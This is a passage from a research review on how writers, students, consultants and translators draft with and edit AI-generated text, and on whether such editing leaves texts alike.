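The contribution ratio is the share of the finished essay that the student typed. The edit ratio is the student's share of all the text added and deleted during writing. Suppose a student types 300 words, asks the chatbot to rewrite them, deletes the original and pastes in a 320-word version. The contribution ratio is 0, but the edit ratio is 600/920, or 0.65. A student who pastes the same 320 words without writing anything scores 0 on both.

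Clustering the students on these two numbers gave four profiles.

| Profile | Students | Contribution ratio | Edit ratio | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Type the essay themselves |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mix pasted and typed text |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Write a draft, then replace it with the chatbot's version |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Paste a generated essay almost unchanged |

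In 62 of the 77 sessions, the finished essay was almost entirely typed by the student or almost entirely pasted. CoAuthor's writers typed 73% of their text on average, and many sessions fell between these extremes. The people and tasks differ, but a tool that supplies whole essays would plausibly produce more all-or-nothing decisions than one that supplies sentences. The students also had little at stake, because their reward, a raffle for a $10 gift card, did not depend on the quality of the essay.

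Drafters and Vibe Writers would both get a high adoption score, because nearly all their final words came from the model. But many Drafters supplied the argument themselves, so their essays may differ from one another in ways that Vibe Writers' essays don't.

### Editing a finished draft

In all these studies, people composed and edited in the same session. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), however, analyzed 869 sessions in which participants only had to revise a complete abstract of a computer science paper. Some abstracts were written by the papers' authors and others by AI, and the experimenters disclosed the source to only some participants. Participants had an incentive to produce a version that at least two expert reviewers would accept after comparing it with the original.

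The researchers grouped about 236,000 edits into 3,941 bursts, each a run of changes in one place, and clustered the bursts by features such as pauses, cursor movement and the amount of text affected. They sorted the sixteen resulting clusters into four families:

- substitution, replacing text in place (30% of bursts)
- expansion, adding text (28%)
- pruning, removing text (23%)
- restructuring, reworking a sentence or more with several kinds of edit (19%)

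Among participants with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract was by AI reduced the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. Learning that it was by a person had the opposite effect. Participants with a bachelor's degree or less showed no such shift. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to stigma against AI text, though it is odd that stigma would lead people to replace more of the words but leave more of the structure alone.

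The AI abstracts started out with clearer sentences than the human abstracts but weaker connections between ideas. These differences remained after an average of about 270 edits per session. The task probably contributed, since reviewers were checking that the revised abstract was faithful to the original. Editors also tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest. This may be partly a statistical effect, because a passage with an unusually high score is likely to score closer to average after almost any change.

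### Reactive writing

Keystrokes show that a writer accepted a sentence, but not why. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from the US and the UK wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested continuations at the cursor whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers randomly gave each participant a version instructed to argue either a positive or a critical view of social media. Right after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer and described what they had been thinking at each suggestion.

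The researchers used these interviews to describe a three-step process they call reactive writing, in which people get their ideas by responding to suggestions instead of searching their own memory first.

The first is attention capture. A writer pauses to think of the next point, and a finished sentence appears. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

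The writer then decides whether to keep the sentence, based mainly on whether they agree with it. Bhat and colleagues call this agreement-governed inclusion. Weak agreement was often enough, and some participants accepted anything that didn't contradict what they meant to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences because they were well written. Two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

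The last step is post-hoc personalization, where the writer adapts the suggestion or builds on it. People shortened sentences, swapped in words they use more often, and added examples from their own lives. One participant deleted "overall" from a claim that social media is good for society overall, which made the claim more cautious but kept it as the starting point. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about. A participant who disliked the positive assistant's arguments spent part of the essay answering them, and so covered topics the assistant had raised.

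Participants generally felt in full control. They could reject any suggestion and change any sentence later, and one said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. But they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Three of the 19 found the assistant constantly intrusive, so the process doesn't describe everyone equally well.

### How far the suggested topics traveled

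To see whether the pattern held more widely, Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with a similar assistant. Of these, 829 had AI suggestions and 462 were control sessions without AI. They used language models to propose topics and label the text, and chose the final 20 topics, such as "Addiction and distraction", by hand.

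Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The pauses of the control group, who wrote without the assistant, would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. The extra time is consistent with people stopping to read and judge the suggestions.

Topics from the suggestions also carried over into the finished text. With the critical assistant, "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the passages that participants had accepted directly, the link between suggested and written topics weakened but did not disappear.

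| | Whole essay | Only text the participant typed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic frequency explained by the suggestions | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion seen | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

If 20% of people would mention a topic anyway, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29%.

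These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed, so someone who began writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. Some topics are also common in discussions of social media even without an assistant. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about harms than the controls did, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits. But that comparison covers whole essays, including accepted text, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions changed what people typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues say that their findings are not strictly causal. They also report that writers with AI covered a narrower range of topics, but their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, not a diversity score.

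### From the cursor to the chat window

Attention capture is the step least likely to carry over to drafts that people request in a chat. A chatbot responds only when prompted, so it can't interrupt someone who has paused to think. Participants in the reactive writing study couldn't change their assistant's stance, but someone using a chatbot can decide on a position first and put it in the prompt. One student in *NIRVANA* did this when requesting a complete essay, then used the result only as a reference and wrote a different essay.

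The later steps could be stronger in a chat. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) reviewed theories of collaborative writing in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* and argued that delegating to AI turns planning, writing and reviewing into planning, delegating and reviewing. Someone who requests a full draft may write no sentences of their own. Rejecting the draft's main argument means starting again, which is more work than rejecting one suggested sentence. The review didn't test this, and it concerns workplace documents, not stories or school essays.

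Two other sessions in *NIRVANA* show that something like reactive writing can happen in a chat. One student pasted in the assignment, which offered three perspectives, adopted the one ChatGPT had picked, and made small edits to match their own style. *NIRVANA* classes this student as a Collaborator. Jelson and colleagues note that the student may simply have agreed with ChatGPT. Another student, classed as a Lead Author, took ideas from ChatGPT's answer but wrote the essay alone. These are single cases, and no one has yet repeated the topic analysis on chatbot drafts.

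GPT-3 is also several generations old. Newer models write more polished prose, and people might accept more of it, since some participants accepted sentences for their style. Newer models also follow instructions better, so writers who know what they want can get a draft closer to it.

The deliberate bias limits what we can learn from the study about persuasion, because an ordinary chatbot has no hidden instruction to attack or defend social media. The bias is less of a problem for learning about collective diversity. Writers with the critical assistant saw many suggestions on the same few topics, and a chatbot with no slant could have a similar effect if its default drafts often used the same examples.

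## Interviews and workplace observation: how writers describe dividing the work

Unlike most recorded sessions, interviews reach people who have used AI for months or years on their own novels, articles and client work. They can explain why they accept a chapter from the model or reject a sentence. The samples are small. Because people may misdescribe their own habits, several of these studies also watched the writers work.

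### Creative writers who already use AI

Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *From Pen to Prompt*, interviewed 18 creative writers who used AI regularly and watched each of them write for about half an hour, live or, in one case, on video. They place 15 of the writers on a spectrum:

- Six use AI mainly for tasks around the writing, such as research and feedback. One essayist explored themes with ChatGPT but won't include a single line from it, because they feel they can't credit it.
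- Four generate text a little at a time. A writer of fan fiction let a tool called NovelAI continue the story, corrected its logic, and wrote passages by hand to direct the dialogue and pacing.
- Five generate and revise whole scenes or chapters. A romance novelist has the tool Novelcrafter turn plot points into prose and then edits it, which the novelist compares to having "an electronic ghostwriter do your first draft."

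The essayist and the fan fiction writer both said that ownership mattered to them, so a writer's values don't predict the division of work very well. Whether a writer relies on writing for income may predict it better. All four writers whom Guo and colleagues list as relying on it are in the group that generates scenes or chapters, and one of them said that more books bring in more money.

The three writers left off the spectrum, two poets and a songwriter, use the model's text as raw material. One poet asks the model for entire first drafts and rewrites them extensively, keeping phrases that sound slightly odd and looking for ways to make the AI less predictable. This poet is probably the study's clearest example of a writer editing for originality.

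Guo and colleagues also describe how writers decide when to use AI. Writers who know what they want to say and how to say it tend to write without AI. Those who know what they want to say but can't phrase it ask for wording, and those with no clear idea ask for possibilities. Even a bad answer can help by showing writers what they don't want. But if this account is right, the model's ideas enter a text mostly where the writer has few ideas of their own to compare them with.

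Another romance novelist revised Novelcrafter's prose by prompting Claude until the text matched what they had in mind, so a second model did much of the rewriting.

### Guarding the ideas or guarding the wording

Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviewed 15 writers, all of whom had used ChatGPT. The writers wanted the most control over whatever they saw as their main contribution.

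Writers of academic and other non-fiction usually wanted to keep control of the ideas, while fiction writers usually wanted to keep control of the wording. One non-fiction writer gave ChatGPT ideas to organize and still regarded them as their own. A novelist was least willing to give up control of individual sentences, and described many of their story ideas as "out in the ether culturally already."

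The same novelist would happily delegate most of the work of writing up a research paper. The interviewee who lets ChatGPT organize ideas was talking about non-fiction, but also writes poetry. How writers divide the work therefore seems to depend more on what they are writing than on who they are.

The adoption score tracks wording, not ideas. One hobbyist fantasy writer in the study sometimes asks AI for a writing prompt and an initial setting, then writes the story alone. This writer would score low even if other people's stories shared the setting. An academic who has ChatGPT phrase an unusual argument would score high.

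How much writers hand over to AI also depends on how much time they have, how important the text is, what they find difficult, and how much they trust the AI. One researcher who is short of time lists points in order and asks ChatGPT to draft from the list. Another writer would give AI "almost all the work" on an unimportant email but very little on a project that mattered to them. The fantasy writer wants help with describing scenes, which they consider a weakness, but not with characters' thoughts or conversations. One interviewee who distrusts AI finds something to object to in every paragraph it writes, and so feels that it has hardly influenced them.

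The tools don't always match these preferences. Reza and colleagues sorted 62 systems from the papers by the main role that each gives the AI:

- a coach that guides the writer through drafts and exercises (19 systems)
- a guide to alternative ideas and versions (11)
- a co-writer whose text goes into the finished piece (23)
- an editor that gives feedback (9)

Half of the 20 systems for creative writing were in the co-writer group, although the fiction writers in the interviews were the most protective of their sentences. One researcher did all the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

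### Competing with the model

Creative writers who choose to use AI are an unusual group. In *AI Rivalry as a Craft*, Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) interviewed 25 writing professionals in the United States, including some who avoid or resent AI. The interviewees had 17 years of experience on average and had known about generative AI for at least a year.

The researchers classified what these professionals did by whether it resisted or embraced AI, and by whether it expanded their role or cut it back. That gave four strategies:

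- Human-driven expansion means doing more of what AI does badly. A journalist at a local paper adds interviews with residents and details about nearby businesses to compete with sites that publish AI text.
- Human-driven localization means narrowing the job to protect it. Some writers market their work as "boutique" or "organic." A screenwriter whose clients now want scripts fast and cheap does less research and fewer rounds of revision.
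- AI-driven expansion means using AI to improve the work. A social media writer asks ChatGPT for ten descriptions of a web page and combines the parts he likes.
- AI-driven delegation means handing over tedious or difficult work. The owner of a science publishing house replaced the entire writing staff with ChatGPT.

The journalist's additions resemble those Mysore and colleagues found in chat logs, where users supplied facts that only they could know. Such additions should make an article less like anyone else's. The screenwriter's response could make the writing more like other people's, and Varanasi and colleagues warn that employers may find it harder to tell such work from AI text.

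In the publisher's account, the owner used to explain every edit to the staff and wait two days for a new version. With ChatGPT, which was "easy to keep beating on," the owner re-prompted instead of giving notes to a writer.

The strategies describe what writers do, and one writer can use several. A brand writer's employer required staff to generate text with AI and then edit it. She resisted by sneaking in a few paragraphs of her own, though this took longer. A children's ghostwriter who avoids AI in his creative work asked ChatGPT to name a school in a story about a shy duckling. He used none of its suggestions, but they led him to a name of his own.

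*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 403 writing professionals that measured rivalry and collaboration with AI separately, so one person could score high on both. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, and those who saw it as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills. Writers who scored high on both reported being productive and working hard to maintain their skills, but they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator.

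According to NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), rivals reported more experience with generative AI than writers who scored low on both rivalry and collaboration.

The survey questioned writers only once, so it can't show that rivalry preserves skill. Writers who already practice a lot may be more inclined to compete. It also measured what writers said they did to maintain their skills, so it doesn't establish that collaborators write worse than before. The researchers chose this measure partly because professionals may not notice their own decline.

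### Consultants who split, mix or hand over the task

The best-known typology comes from a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Steven Randazzo and colleagues asked them to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment, and to write a memo to its chief executive. The consultants could use a tool built on GPT-4, now an old model, however they wished (Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*). The researchers logged the consultants' exchanges with the tool and held follow-up interviews.

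*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups that differ in who decides what needs doing and who decides how to do it.

| Group | Share | Who decides what | Who decides how | Reported effect on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Learned more about the business task, little about using AI |
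| Cyborgs | 60% | Consultant | Largely the AI | Learned to work with AI, kept their existing expertise |
| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Gained neither kind of skill |

Centaurs divide the task between themselves and the AI. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* gives the example of a consultant who asked the AI how to calculate an industry's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs mix their own work with the AI's at every stage. They break the task into steps, challenge the AI's answers and ask it to check its own work. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one prompt and accepted the output. In this group, 44% (about 12% of all the consultants) changed nothing, and the rest made only superficial edits.

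Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs did so less often, partly because the model's replies sometimes persuaded them of a wrong answer when they asked it to check its work. Memos by centaurs and cyborgs were about equally persuasive, and those by self-automators were less persuasive.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. Their advantage in accuracy also depended on GPT-4 making mistakes they could avoid, so a stronger model might reduce that advantage.

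The evidence on skills is weaker still, because it comes from one task, which can show what people practiced but not whether a skill grew or faded over a career. The self-automators missed a chance to learn, but the warning that they will lose expertise is a prediction. Walsh also describes the cyborgs less favorably, as having gained little expertise in the subject itself.

The most useful finding for measuring AI use may be that edit rates can fail to distinguish two of the groups. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who refines a text through many prompts and accepts the final version can have the same edit rate as a self-automator who accepts the first version. Adoption scores can also fail to distinguish them.

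### Students and researchers at work

An article in Stuff by the lead researcher describes a 2026 pilot study at Kennesaw State University with only 20 undergraduates. The students had 20 minutes to draft a thesis and some paragraphs on whether striving for perfection is worthwhile, using AI as they normally would. They thought aloud while software recorded the screen. The researchers left the room so the students would feel less observed.

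Four patterns recurred:

- Many students asked AI for ideas or a thesis at the start, and often continued drafting alone.
- Students usually edited the AI text they used. One told the AI that it was not following the prompt and should try again.
- Some rejected AI text that seemed generic or unrelated to their argument.
- Some turned to AI when stuck. One explained, "I used a lot of AI because I was struggling."

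The article gives no counts for these patterns. Its statement that students rarely accepted AI text unedited seems to suggest a lower rate than in *NIRVANA*, where 14 of 77 students pasted in an essay almost unchanged. But at that rate only three or four students in a group of 20 would do so, which might still count as "rarely." The Kennesaw students also didn't have to finish, so they had less reason to paste in a complete essay.

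Monge Roffarello, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Computer Science Researchers Design Their Co-Writing Experiences With AI*, watched 19 researchers working on their own projects and interviewed them afterwards. None relied only on AI to generate text. The five styles they found concern how people adapt to their tools:

- teaching, such as updating a chatbot on what they have already written
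- resisting, by not using an assistant or its suggestions
- repurposing, or finding new uses for an assistant
- orchestrating, or combining several tools
- complying, such as following a grammar checker until it gives a perfect score

Accepting grammar checkers' suggestions could make texts more alike even when writers don't ask AI for a draft, since many people use the same few checkers. The novelist in Reza and colleagues' study breaks grammatical rules for effect and doesn't want AI to correct those choices.

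### What self-report can miss

People can describe their habits honestly and still miss the AI's influence. The writers in the reactive writing study felt in control while following the assistant's suggestions. The interviewee who objects to every AI paragraph may be right that the AI has little effect on them, but confirming this would require comparing their text with what they would have written alone.

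Some people also have reason to overstate how much they rewrite. One of Guo and colleagues' participants felt "like an imposter" for using AI, and the brand writer who sneaks in her own paragraphs believes that a reputation for supporting AI can end a career. "Heavy editing" also has no fixed meaning in an interview, and could refer to a new plot or to a changed word in every sentence.

Recruitment adds to the problem, because Guo and colleagues found some of their writers through online forums about AI, where people with elaborate methods are probably common. Someone who pastes in the AI's first draft has less to talk about and less reason to volunteer. Walsh similarly reports that self-automators may be more common in ordinary offices than among the consultants, because the consultants were diligent and knew researchers were studying them.

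Watching people work reduces reliance on their memory, but it can change what they do. A few of the writers Guo and colleagues observed felt self-conscious or rushed, and one spent less time than usual between rounds of prompting.

The main limitation of interviews for studying collective diversity is that writers don't see what the model gives everyone else, so even honest answers can't show whether their texts resemble other people's. None of these studies compared the finished texts with one another.

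### Who writes first and who changes last

The typologies are easier to compare if we ask who writes the first full text and who makes the last change to it. None of the studies sorted people this way, so the entries below are inferences from the definitions and cases.

| People studied | Category | First full text | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writers | Use AI around the writing | Writer | Writer |
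| | Generate a little at a time | Both, in turns | Usually the writer |
| | Generate scenes or chapters | Model | Writer, or a model that the writer directs |
| Writers in varied fields | Guard the ideas | Often the model, from the writer's notes | Either |
| | Guard the wording | Writer | Writer |
| Writing professionals | Human-driven expansion | Writer, unless an employer requires AI | Writer |
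| | Human-driven localization | Writer | Writer |
| | AI-driven expansion | Either | Usually the writer |
| | AI-driven delegation | Often the model | Either |
| Consultants | Centaurs | Consultant | Consultant, or the model when it polishes the text |
| | Cyborgs | Either | Either |
| | Self-automators | Model | Model for 44%, otherwise the consultant |
| Students | Four recurring patterns | Student, or both | Unknown, as essays could be unfinished |

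The computer science researchers' five styles are missing because neither question can be answered from them. For example, a person could teach a chatbot about their paper before asking it for a draft or after writing one themselves.

Some categories match well. Self-automators resemble the Vibe Writers in *NIRVANA*, since in both groups the model writes the text and the person changes little or nothing. Creative writers who keep AI out of the text resemble centaurs, except that centaurs sometimes have the model refine what they wrote. A centaur who accepts a full rewrite does much the same thing as *NIRVANA*'s Drafters, who wrote an essay and replaced it with the chatbot's version.

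The first question alone would group self-automators with novelists who generate chapters. The second question separates those novelists from a consultant who submits the memo unchanged, because one of the novelists reads every word before publishing and several rewrite much of the generated text.

Other categories only appear to match. Reza and colleagues' interviewees insisted on having the final say, but a writer can have the final say by approving a paragraph without changing it. Rivalry describes a writer's attitude toward AI. The brand writer resists AI, but her employer has the model write the first draft, so a colleague who welcomed that policy would have the same entry in the first column. The consultants' categories cover the analysis as well as the memo, so a centaur may work independently mostly on the calculations and leave ordinary AI phrasing in the text that the chief executive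 reads.

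## Comparisons of AI drafts before and after human editing

Because interviews show only what writers think they change, several research teams have given people a finished text, asked them to improve it and compared the two versions. Unlike most people who use a chatbot, these editors didn't write the prompt, so they usually had no plan of their own to compare with the draft.

An edit can correct a draft without making it less like other people's texts. Deleting a cliché usually improves a story, but if everyone who gets a similar draft deletes the same cliché, the finished stories resemble one another as much as before. Most of these studies measure whether editing corrects drafts, and their evidence on whether it makes texts differ from one another is mostly indirect.

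### Seven faults in AI paragraphs

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. To get realistic tasks, the researchers took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from The New Yorker, and had GPT-4o turn each into a short writing instruction. They also prompted the models to be original and avoid clichés.

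Before the main study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 or so labels into seven categories. In the main study, the writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. They assigned each edit to a category and chose "other" only ten times.

| Fault | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
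| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A long sentence about a drunk friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | An expressway no longer looms as "a concrete behemoth" and simply "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | A realization that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" becomes "Her mother would never come back" |
| Purple prose (overly ornate writing) | About 17% for this and the next two together | Sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" become "She cried" |
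| Lack of specificity and detail | | An opening about a doctor's "fall from grace" becomes an account of the injuries he treats |
| Tense inconsistency | | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

The proportions were similar for all three models, which suggests that removing these faults also removes some of what AI texts have in common. But many of the shared features survived the editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were common in the AI paragraphs but rarer in the published ones. The writers changed one such pattern, found in phrases like "a mix of fear and", 54% of the time, but changed another, found in "the weight of past grievances", only 27% of the time.

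About three-quarters of the edits replaced words, 18% deleted text and 8% inserted it. By an automatic measure, 70% of the replacements and insertions kept the meaning. The rest, about a quarter of all edits, changed it, although the researchers call their cut-off fuzzy. In one of these, a writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with the fact that a woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. This gives the scene a new conflict that another editor would be unlikely to invent.

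The models are from 2024, and newer ones may have different faults.

### Three editors, one paragraph

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two averaged about six. Their agreement on which passages needed work was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when they also had to name the same fault.

One of these paragraphs had numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle." The first writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back," and the third cut the phrase. Only the second replaced it with a new image, of numbers "barreling over one another."

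Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such differences between editors prevent homogenization. They didn't test this by comparing the edited paragraphs with one another. That would have been a weak test, because when editors start from identical copies of a text, their edits can only make the copies less similar.

When people use a chatbot separately, their drafts usually differ a little, and correcting the drafts can make them more alike. One AI paragraph described a woman named Janet, whose mind was "a whirlpool of restless thoughts." A writer and a model edited the sentence independently, and both replaced it with a plain statement that Janet lay in bed unable to sleep. If another person's draft had compared her mind to a storm, the same correction would have made the two texts more similar.

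### Which version the writers preferred

Twelve of the 18 writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the AI original, one a writer had edited, and one a model had edited using examples of the writers' changes. Three writers judged each set without knowing how the versions differed, and nobody judged a paragraph they had edited.

Judges ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time. Its average rank was about 1.5, compared with 1.99 for the AI-edited version and 2.51 for the unedited one. No version was written by a person without AI, so the ranking can't show whether edited AI text is as good as human text. The judges had also spent weeks correcting the same seven faults, and ordinary readers may care less about them.

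For half the sets, the model received passages that a writer had already marked as faulty. This did not change its average rank, so its main weakness seems to have been rewriting faulty passages rather than finding them. It was worst at adding specific detail, the kind of edit most likely to make a text different from others.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, later used a larger set of 1,282 edited paragraphs to train models that score writing quality. To automate correction, they had a model produce several edited versions of a draft and used the score to pick one. Nine experienced writers agreed with the scoring model's rankings 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. If many people used the same scoring model, their prose might become more alike, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this.

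### Abstracts that already look finished

Creative writers may be unusually hard to please, but the 297 participants in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had a background in computer science. Each edited three abstracts. Some edited published abstracts from a set of 45 conference papers, and others edited versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. About half of each group knew the source. The design is the same as in Da Silva and colleagues' keystroke analysis, and the two papers probably use the same sessions, so they are not independent evidence.

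The researchers picked one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid the participant a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. Reviewers saw the published abstract next to the edited one but didn't know whether the participant had started from AI text. Da Silva and colleagues' keystroke analysis describes the same design and probably uses the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

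The main measure was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1.

| | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI abstract, source undisclosed | 245 | 71% |
| Published abstract, source undisclosed | 310 | 73% |
| AI abstract, source disclosed | 211 | 77% |
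| Published abstract, source disclosed | 248 | 74% |

When participants didn't know the source, they changed about a fifth less of the AI abstracts than of the human-written ones. When they did know, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. According to the paper's conclusion, participants edited AI abstracts more extensively after disclosure, but its averages show that the edits shrank from 245 to 211 characters.

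Readability probably explains part of the gap. Participants rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and people who found an abstract readable edited it less. But Hazra and colleagues don't show how much of the gap readability explains. Its link to confidence is clearer, since participants were more confident about their edited versions of AI abstracts, and nearly half of that difference disappeared once the researchers took readability into account.

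Participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the published ones, while everyone else did the opposite. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people notice the habits of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. People with doctorates might also have been quicker to trust the published abstracts, which follow the conventions of their field.

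The researchers also ran the edited AI abstracts through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Only 18% were no longer classified as AI when participants hadn't known the source, and 23% when they had. Abstracts with more changes were more likely to be classified as human. Roughly four in five kept enough of the model's style for Pangram to detect, even though reviewers accepted most of them.

A detector doesn't compare the abstracts with one another, so its results are indirect evidence that they still shared a style after editing. Participants also had little reason to make their abstracts different. Everyone who worked on the same paper had to report the same findings, and an unusual abstract could have lost them the bonus.

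### Novices describing videos

Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening on screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners each described five videos of about two minutes, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. The model wrote two of the drafts with only an instruction to describe the scene. For the other two, it also had professional guidelines, the soundtrack's transcript and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

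| | From scratch | Simple draft | Guided draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Deletions per video | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text revisions per video | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Insertions per video | – | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of the result credited to AI | – | 67% | 93% |

Participants worked from scratch only on two easy cooking videos, but working with AI drafts took about as long for easy videos as for difficult ones. Most of the time saved therefore came from having a good draft. Participants made many deletions mostly because the simple drafts were repetitive, and 83% of the deletions removed a clip that duplicated one nearby. One neuroscience video accounted for almost two-thirds of the deletions.

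The last row of the table needs some care. For each clip of narration, Do and colleagues calculate how much of the AI version remains:

$$R=0.45\,S_{\text{text}}+0.45\,S_{\text{timing}}+0.05\,S_{\text{playback}}+0.05\,S_{\text{voice}}$$

Each *S* runs from 0, for a complete change, to 1, for no change. If an editor replaces all of a clip's text but leaves its timing, playback and voice alone, *R* is still 0.55, whereas an adoption score based on matching words would be 0. The 93% therefore measures the whole production and overstates how many of the words came from the model.

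Editors missed many of the errors in the guided drafts. One draft included an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised that description. Both the guided and simple drafts for a cooking video omitted an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 participants who worked from scratch included it, compared with five of eight who had the guided draft and one of six who had the simple draft. The groups are small, but people seem to check what a draft contains more readily than they look for omissions.

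The draft's wording also affected what people added. A simple draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* referred to Rapunzel as "the woman." One participant added the moment when she hides, which the draft had left out, but still called her "the woman." This is a single case of anchoring, in which the participant used the draft's vocabulary even in a new sentence.

This study also has the most direct evidence that different people keep the same sentences. Among clips whose draft at least one editor left unchanged, the typical guided draft was left unchanged by 80% of the people who received it, compared with 57% for the simple drafts. All 14 people who had the guided draft for *Tangled* kept "Rapunzel wedges a green chair against the door handle." Better drafts saved time but left more identical text in the final descriptions. However, Do and colleagues gave everyone in a condition the same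 draft, and they didn't measure how similar the descriptions written from scratch were to one another.

Some of the more individual edits were arguably mistakes in audio description, though they would be ordinary choices in a short story. One participant wrote that a character was "afraid that he may wake up at any moment," although traditional guidelines discourage interpretation. Another called a red sauce ketchup when nothing in the video identified it.

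### Post-editese

Translators were correcting machine translations, a practice called post-editing, long before chatbots existed. Early comparisons mostly counted errors and found post-edited translations as good as or better than human ones. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) instead looked for traces of machine translation that remain after the errors are corrected.

The name "post-editese" builds on "translationese," the ways translations differ from texts written directly in a language. Translations tend to be simpler and more standardized, and to keep some features of the source language. Post-editese is the further difference between a corrected machine translation and one a person wrote from scratch.

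One of Toral's measures is the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

Toral compared the variety of words in human translations, machine translations and post-edited translations (machine translations corrected by people), using three collections of news and subtitles. The measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "The cat saw the dog" scores 0.8. In all six comparisons, the average score for post-edited text fell between those for machine and human text. For English subtitles translated into German, the machine versions scored 10.9% below the human ones, and the post-edited versions 3.9% below. For German news translated into English, the figures were 2.9% and 2.1%. Across the six comparisons, post-editing closed about 30% to 80% of the gap between machine and human text.

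Word order showed a similar pattern. In five of the six comparisons, post-edited text stayed closer to the word order of the source language than human translation did. Toral attributes both results to priming, which is close to what research on AI drafts calls anchoring. Machine translation tends to use the most common translation of a word, and a translator who sees an acceptable translation has no reason to look for another.

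The evidence has weaknesses. In the subtitle collection, the post-editors were professionals, but the people who translated from scratch may not have been. Toral also reviews a 2017 study by Joke Daems and colleagues that found no post-editese, whether translation students tried to spot the corrected texts or a program analysed 55 linguistic features.

The systems Toral studied predate today's language models, so the effect may now be larger or smaller. The abstracts that were still classified as AI-written after editing are a rough modern parallel. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compares people and language models as editors of translations. Human editors changed 52% of the segments in a draft, while the models overwrote 87–99% of the segments in human drafts. An editor who leaves half of a draft unchanged preserves more of its original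 character, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The study doesn't test whether AI translations keep traces of the model after they are corrected.

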